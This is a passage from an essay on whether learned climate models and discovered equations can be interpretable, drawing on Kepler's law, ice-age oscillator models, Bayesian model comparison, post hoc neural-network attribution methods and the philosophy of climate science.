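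They therefore define a learned model as interpretable, whether or not it is sparse, if someone can derive it from basic physical principles or if it is an empirical part of a model derived from those principles.

The definition captures something important, but it has an odd consequence for closures. A cloud-cover scheme has a fixed place in a climate model whose main equations come from physics, so it seems to count as interpretable whether it is the 11-parameter equation of Grundner and colleagues or a neural network with thousands of weights. Rowan and Doostan accept this for stored energy, which they would call interpretable even as a neural network. But transparency is useful even when it adds no physical meaning. Because Grundner and colleagues had a written equation, it was easy to see that it would predict more cloud as very dry air dried further, and to correct it.

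Being able to derive a result is also not enough to explain it. Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026), in *From Observation to Insight*, recall a classic example from the philosophy of science. If the sun stands at 45 degrees, a 10-metre flagpole casts a 10-metre shadow, and one can calculate either length from the other. The pole's height explains the shadow's length, but not the reverse. An explanation therefore also needs a direction, and one way to find it is to ask what would happen if someone changed one of the lengths. Perturbing a learned model and comparing its response with that of the real system is the same kind of test.

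### Can an equation be both new and interpretable?

Rowan and Doostan conclude that novelty and interpretability conflict. If every term in the library stands for a known process, the learned equation is interpretable, but it can only show which known processes are present. If the search returns an unfamiliar term, the equation may be new, but no one can interpret it until someone finds a derivation. Fundamental principles can never be interpretable in their sense, because there is nothing more basic to derive them from.

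This restricts Earth science less than it might restrict fundamental physics. Researchers know the laws that govern air, water and radiation, but they don't know which processes control a particular phenomenon. An equation made entirely of familiar terms can answer that question. It would be a real discovery to establish that El Niño is stronger than La Niña because of random winds rather than the ocean's nonlinear response, even though both mechanisms are already familiar. Rowan and Doostan would class this as estimating missing terms, not discovering a law.

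The hardest case for their view is Kepler, whom papers on equation discovery often cite as a model. By 1619 Johannes Kepler had published three laws of planetary motion, one of which relates the time $T$ that a planet needs for one orbit to its average distance $a$ from the sun. With time in years and distance in units of the Earth's distance,

$$T^2 = a^3$$

Mars is 1.524 times as far from the sun as the Earth, which gives 1.88 years, the correct value. Kepler had no idea why the law held. Some 70 years later Newton showed that it followed from his mechanics and his law of gravity. For a circular orbit the derivation takes one line. Gravity, $GM/a^2$, has to supply the acceleration that keeps the planet on its circle, $4\pi^2 a/T^2$, and so

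$$T^2 = \frac{4\pi^2}{GM}\,a^3$$

where $M$ is the mass of the sun and $G$ the gravitational constant. The derivation adds something that Kepler's fit could not supply. It shows that the constant depends on the mass at the centre, so the moons of Jupiter follow the same law with a different constant. It also shows why the law is only approximate, since the planets attract one another too.

Under Rowan and Doostan's definition, which might seem too strict, Kepler's laws were useful but not yet interpretable before Newton derived them in 1687. Rowan and Doostan argue that the laws' short form allowed Newton to derive them. No one is likely to derive the exact expression inside a trained neural network, so sparsity keeps a later explanation possible.

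Kepler's law is a misleading example because we already know that it lasted. The eighteenth-century Titius-Bode rule is just as short. It puts the planets at distances of $0.4 + 0.3 \times 2^n$ astronomical units, with $n$ counting up from 0 at Venus. It predicted new bodies at 2.8 and 19.6, and astronomers later found Ceres at 2.8 and Uranus at 19.2. But the next value is 38.8, while Neptune is at 30.1, and the rule has no accepted derivation. In 1800, no one could have told from the two formulas alone which would last. The same is usually true of learned climate equations, which are often based on much less data.

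### Many causes for the same ice ages

Ice sheets have grown and shrunk roughly every 100,000 years for most of the past million years. Sea level was 120 metres lower than today when the ice last peaked, 21,000 years ago, according to *Challenges for ice age dynamics* (Crucifix, Lenoir and Mitsui, 2015). The evidence comes largely from shells in seabed sediment, whose ratio of heavy to light oxygen is higher when the climate is colder and more water is frozen on land.

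Changes in the Earth's orbit are part of the cause of the glacial cycle. The tilt of the axis varies over about 41,000 years, and the season in which the Earth is closest to the sun shifts over 19,000 to 24,000 years. These changes redistribute sunlight between seasons and latitudes by as much as 50 watts per square metre in a month. The shape of the orbit varies over roughly 100,000 years, but this changes the yearly total of sunlight by no more than 0.1 percent. Scientists therefore need something within the climate system to explain the length of the glacial cycle.

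Earth system models take too long to run over such periods, so researchers use low-order models. One of them, in a study by Carson, Crucifix and colleagues (2018), *Quantifying Age and Model Uncertainties in Palaeoclimate Data and Dynamical Climate Models*, has two variables. Without its noise and some further terms for the ice, it reads

$$\frac{dX_1}{dt} = -\delta X_2 - F(t), \qquad \frac{dX_2}{dt} = \alpha\delta\left(X_1 + X_2 - \tfrac{1}{3}X_2^3\right)$$

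$X_1$ is the ice volume relative to its average, $F(t)$ is the effect of the orbit and $\alpha$ is a large number, so $X_2$ reacts much faster than the ice. When $X_1 = 0$, $X_2$ can rest at either +1.73 or −1.73. The ice shrinks at the positive value. Once $X_1$ falls below −2/3, the positive resting point disappears, and $X_2$ jumps to about −2. The ice then grows until $X_1$ exceeds +2/3, and $X_2$ then jumps back. The model therefore produces ice ages even if the orbit never changes.

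Carson and colleagues call $X_2$ a "non-physical variable" that switches between glacial and interglacial states. Crucifix (2011), in *How can a glacial inception be predicted?*, shows that a pair of equations of this type forms the core of several published ice-age models, and suggests that the switch could be the carbon dioxide at the sea surface as ocean circulation changes. The same equations, known in mathematics as the FitzHugh-Nagumo model, also describe how nerve cells respond to electric currents, so we cannot determine from their form what the switch is.

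Crucifix and colleagues list published models that attribute the glacial cycle to ocean mixing and sea ice, to the chemical balance of the ocean, or to feedbacks between temperature and carbon dioxide. They warn against choosing among these models by their simulated sea level. *A phase-space model for Pleistocene ice volume* (2011) similarly argues that 100,000-year cycles can arise in so many ways that it is hard to determine which model, if any, is right.

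### Why rival models give the same dates

A model with the wrong mechanism can often still produce ice ages at the right times. In *Consequences of pacing the Pleistocene 100 kyr ice ages*, Tziperman, Raymo and colleagues (2006) explain this by phase locking, in which an oscillation adjusts to an outside rhythm until the two periods are in a ratio of whole numbers. Christiaan Huygens discovered the effect in the seventeenth century, when he noticed that two pendulum clocks hanging from the same wooden frame fell into step.

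Their demonstration model has an ice volume $V$ and a sea-ice switch:

$$\frac{dV}{dt} = (p_0 - kV)(1 - a) - S - S_M I(t)$$

Snow adds ice at a rate that falls as the ice sheets grow, and melting removes it at a rate $S$ that rises with summer sunlight $I(t)$. When the ice volume $V$ reaches 45 million cubic kilometres, sea ice spreads and cuts snowfall by 46 percent ($a = 0.46$). Once the ice sheets have shrunk to 3 million cubic kilometres, the sea ice melts and $a$ returns to zero. With a constant orbit and the published constants, the ice takes about 99,000 years to grow and 14,000 to melt.

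The same constants show how the orbit can set the dates. Just below the upper threshold, the ice grows by only 0.16 million cubic kilometres per thousand years. A change of one standard deviation in summer sunlight alters this rate by 0.95 million, about six times as much. A period of warm summers can therefore keep the ice below the threshold until cooler summers push it across.

Tziperman and colleagues started runs of the model from different ice volumes. The runs stayed out of step under a constant orbit, but under the real variations in sunlight they merged into a single curve within a few hundred thousand years. This curve roughly matched the oxygen record, except at the end of the last ice age. When the forcing was a regular wave with a 40,000-year period, the model locked to a period of exactly 80,000 years. Runs could then settle on either of two sets of dates, 40,000 years apart,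 because shifting a regular wave by one period leaves it unchanged. The real orbit never repeats exactly, so only one set of dates remained.

Phase locking requires only that the oscillation be nonlinear, so that its period can change with its size, and that friction or some other loss erase the effect of the starting point. Models based on carbon dioxide, sea ice or collapsing ice sheets can all meet these conditions, so many wrong models would also match the dates. The problem goes further here than in the El Niño dispute, where rival models matched the statistics of events but not a whole sequence of dates.

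The locking also makes it hard to tell which part of the orbit matters. Tziperman and colleagues could make the model resemble the record with the tilt alone, or with the season of closest approach to the Sun alone, by changing most coefficients by less than 10 percent. They also fitted a linear random process to the output of their nonlinear model and got a reasonably good match, so a successful linear fit to the real record doesn't rule out a nonlinear cause.

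It is less certain whether the orbit sets the dates of the real ice ages. The locking in their model survived some noise, although runs occasionally drifted apart. Crucifix and colleagues report that small changes in the parameters or weak random disturbances can alter the sequence of ice ages in oscillator models of this kind.

### Can statistics choose the right model?

Carson, Crucifix and colleagues (2015), in *Bayesian model selection for the glacial-interglacial cycle*, disputed the common view that a single record contains too little information to distinguish between models of the cycle. They compared the models using Bayes factors. A Bayes factor is the probability of the data under one model divided by their probability under another, with each probability averaged over the parameter values that seemed plausible beforehand. The averaging penalizes parameters that don't improve the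 fit.

In a test on simulated data, the method identified the model that had produced the data. A related study, *Obliquity and precession as pacemakers of Pleistocene deglaciations* (2015), also recovered the right orbital cause from simulated data in most but not all cases.

Carson and colleagues then used 363 measurements from one sediment core covering 780,000 years. Sediment builds up unevenly, so someone has to estimate the age of each layer, and two published sets of ages existed for this core. One came from the depth of the layers. The other came from aligning the ice ages with a model driven by summer sunlight. The table gives the base-10 logarithm of each model's support relative to the best one, so −3 means a thousand times less support:

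| Source of the cycle | Orbit included | Ages from depth | Ages aligned with the orbit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon cycle | Yes | −3.2 | −5.8 |
| Carbon cycle | No | −1.7 | −15.5 |
| Sea-ice switch | Yes | −2.9 | −4.0 |
| Sea-ice switch | No | 0 | −12.2 |
| Switch triggered partly by the orbit | Yes | −3.8 | 0 |

The best model was an oscillator with no orbital input when ages came from depth, but a model that cannot oscillate without orbital input when ages were aligned to the orbit. The two sets of ages agree within their stated uncertainties. The calculation has an error of about 2 on this scale, so most differences in the depth column are too small to interpret. The large differences in the last column partly reflect circular reasoning, because the orbit had already been used to date the layers.

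In their 2018 study, Carson and co-workers removed this step by estimating the ages and the model's parameters together. For the same core, the data then supported the version of the two-variable oscillator with orbital forcing by a factor of about 100,000. For another core, the factor was about 1, which means no preference. To show what fixed ages do, they drew four plausible sets of ages for each core and repeated the comparison with each:

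| Core | Ages estimated with the model | Four fixed sets of ages |
|---|---|---|
| ODP677 | $10^5$ | $10^4$, $10^8$, $10^9$, $10^{15}$ |
| ODP846 | 1 | $10^{-2}$, $10^1$, $10^5$, $10^8$ |

Someone who used only one of these sets for the second core could have found either strong support for the orbit or modest evidence against it.

These studies show that careful statistics can test whether the orbit affects the ice ages, but they don't show what the switch is. The 2018 comparison used the same non-physical variable in both versions. The 2015 paper cautions that different physical interpretations may lead to similar equations, so the physical interpretation of the model that a comparison favors may be wrong.

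### Estimating the links between named variables

Another approach starts from physical variables and estimates how they influence one another. Patra, Giorgini and Wettlaufer (2026), in *Stochastic coupling of climate variables and ice volume*, used 800,000 years of data on ice volume, temperature, carbon dioxide, methane and nitrous oxide. In their model, each variable $\eta_i$ follows

$$\frac{d\eta_i}{dt} = a_i(t)\,\eta_i + \sum_{j \neq i} b_{ij}(t)\,(\eta_j - \eta_i) + \text{noise}$$

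The coefficient $b_{ij}$ measures the influence of variable $j$ on variable $i$ and can differ from $b_{ji}$, whereas an ordinary correlation is the same in both directions. All coefficients repeat every 23,500 years, a period linked to Earth's orbit, and take 25 values per period. The data cover 34 periods, so each value is estimated from 34 samples.

Patra and colleagues find that carbon dioxide strongly drives temperature and ice volume, and that ice volume in turn affects carbon dioxide and temperature after a delay. They interpret this as a sign that carbon dioxide plays the dominant role in the transitions between ice ages and warm periods.

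The result fits well with established physics, but the data limit it in two ways. First, before the fit, Patra and colleagues subtracted a smoothed version of each series, using a window of about 3,000 years. This leaves mainly fluctuations that last a few thousand years or less, and the link between carbon dioxide and ice on those timescales may differ from the one that controls a 100,000-year cycle. Second, earlier researchers had used a model to reconstruct the ice volume and temperature series, together with carbon dioxide, from the same oxygen record, so some of the coupling may come from that model. Patra and colleagues say that they don't aim to propose a new theory of what paces the ice ages, and their equations are best understood as a description of how the records move together, including the direction of each link.

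### Explaining a neural network afterwards

Many researchers keep the neural network and try to explain it after training, using post hoc explanation methods that show which inputs produced its output. *Finding the right XAI method* (2023), a guide for climate scientists, points out that these methods work with any network architecture, whereas built-in interpretability requires changing the network. Lai and colleagues cite Toms and co-workers, who used explanation methods to recover meaningful information about El Niño patterns. *Machine Learning for the Physics of Climate* adds that explanation methods can help detect inappropriate use of a model.

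*Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) describes these methods as approximating the relationship between input and output without exposing the model's internal structure. It tests them on Lorenz's convection equations, where the right answer is known. A small calculation shows why the answer is hard to define even there. The equation for $Y$ is

$$\frac{dY}{dt} = 28X - Y - XZ$$

At $X = 10$, $Y = 5$ and $Z = 20$, the rate is $280 - 5 - 200 = 75$. Suppose that a network has learned this equation perfectly and someone asks how much each variable matters. Common methods give different answers:

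| Method | $X$ | $Y$ | $Z$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope: effect of a small change in the input | 8 | −1 | −10 | |
| Slope times the input's value | 80 | −5 | −200 | −125 |
| Integrated gradients, starting from $X = Y = Z = 0$ | 180 | −5 | −100 | 75 |
| Integrated gradients, starting from $X = Y = 0$, $Z = 20$ | 80 | −5 | 0 | 75 |

Integrated gradients adds up the slopes along a straight line from a reference state to the actual one. Its contributions sum to the true rate, but the contribution of $Z$ is −100 or 0 depending on the reference state. All four numbers are correct answers to different questions, and a map of "important regions" in a climate study usually shows only one of them. A reader can calculate all four from the written equation, along with the corresponding numbers for every other state.

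Mamalakis, Ebert-Uphoff and Barnes (2022), in *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience*, ran a larger test on an artificial problem whose output was a sum of separate contributions, one from each point of a map, so they knew each point's exact contribution. They trained a network on it and compared the maps from several explanation methods with the true one. Some methods came close and others did badly, although the network had learned the function almost perfectly. With real data there is no true map, so users can't easily tell whether their method is accurate. *Explainable AI* (2026), a perspective article that favours these methods, warns that explanations produced after the fact can create "a false sense of understanding".

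Even a perfect explanation of a network would only show how the network works. Posner and colleagues illustrate this with an example that recalls Kepler, in which Vafa and co-workers trained networks on planetary orbits. The networks predicted the planets' paths accurately, but tests of what they had learned showed no sign of Newton's mechanics, so an explanation method would have found no law of gravity in them. A written equation has a milder form of this weakness. Readers can see everything it contains, but it may still be only a good description.

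### Understanding a model by its parts

O'Loughlin, Neale and O'Brien (2025), in *Moving beyond post hoc explainable artificial intelligence*, suggest learning from conventional climate models, which no one can understand as a whole either. They distinguish three kinds of understanding. Instrumental understanding means knowing that a model passes a test. Statistical understanding means knowing how a model's outputs relate to its inputs, which is what post hoc methods provide. Component-level understanding means being able to trace a success or failure to a particular part of the model, as when climate modellers attribute an error in rainfall to the convection scheme. They want machine-learning models to be built from parts that make component-level understanding possible.

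Learned equations suit such tests because one can delete a term and refit the rest, as researchers did with the cloud equation and with the El Niño models built by AI agents. The approach works only if the parts can be judged separately. That was doubtful in the extended recharge oscillator, where errors in different coefficients seemed to offset one another. Tuned conventional climate models have the same problem.

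### What philosophers of climate science require

Philosophers disagree about whether a data-driven model can give understanding. The most sceptical is Kawamleh (2021), in *Can Machines Learn How Clouds Work?*. Conventional closures represent physical processes at least indirectly, and Kawamleh argues that replacing them with neural networks that represent no process makes climate predictions less reliable. On this view, such networks fail in new climates because they leave out the processes.

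The experiments on warmer climates support part of this argument, since networks with raw inputs failed there. But Beucler and colleagues greatly reduced the error by using knowledge of the process to rewrite the inputs, without representing convection inside the network.

Knüsel and Baumberger (2020), in *Understanding Climate Phenomena with Data-Driven Models*, set out conditions under which such models can help scientists understand a phenomenon. They judge a model by how accurately and how deeply it represents the phenomenon, and by how well people can grasp it. Scientists can argue that a model is accurate if it agrees with their background knowledge, and they can often simplify it until they can follow it. Knüsel and Baumberger therefore reject the dilemma that scientists either know the processes already and don't need the model, or don't know them and can't tell whether the model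 represents anything. Their argument offers a way to resolve the conflict that Rowan and Doostan describe, because an equation can agree with what is known without following from it.

Agreement with background knowledge is a weak test, however, when several mechanisms agree with it equally well. Every ice-age model in the Bayesian comparison is based on a plausible physical mechanism. We can use background knowledge to rule out a closure that predicts clouds in air without water, but not to choose between sea ice and the carbon cycle as explanations of the ice ages.

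In *Understanding Climate Change with Statistical Downscaling and Machine Learning*, Jebeile, Lam and Räz (2021) find no sharp distinction between machine learning and ordinary statistics. They compare the two on five criteria, including intelligibility, coherence with background knowledge and how well scientists can judge where a model stops being valid. All five are matters of degree, which fits the cases better than a yes-or-no definition does. For example, the recharge oscillator does well on intelligibility and coherence, but its coefficients change sign with the choice of heat variable.

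Posner and colleagues set a higher standard. They describe a mechanism as a set of variables with a rule for how they change, and they measure its value by how many different observations it helps to explain. For them, discovery means building up a stock of mechanisms that people can combine to explain new cases. They regard equation discovery as only one ingredient of this. A law fitted to a single system becomes a mechanism in their sense when it also works, unchanged, in combinations it was not fitted to. Newton's law of gravity meets this standard with planets, moons and tides.

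Reusing an equation across systems supports it as an explanation only if the systems share more than the formula. The gradient model of turbulence recurs in many flows because the same filter produces it. The two-variable oscillator describes both ice sheets and nerve cells, but knowing what the switch is in a nerve cell does not tell us what ends an ice age.
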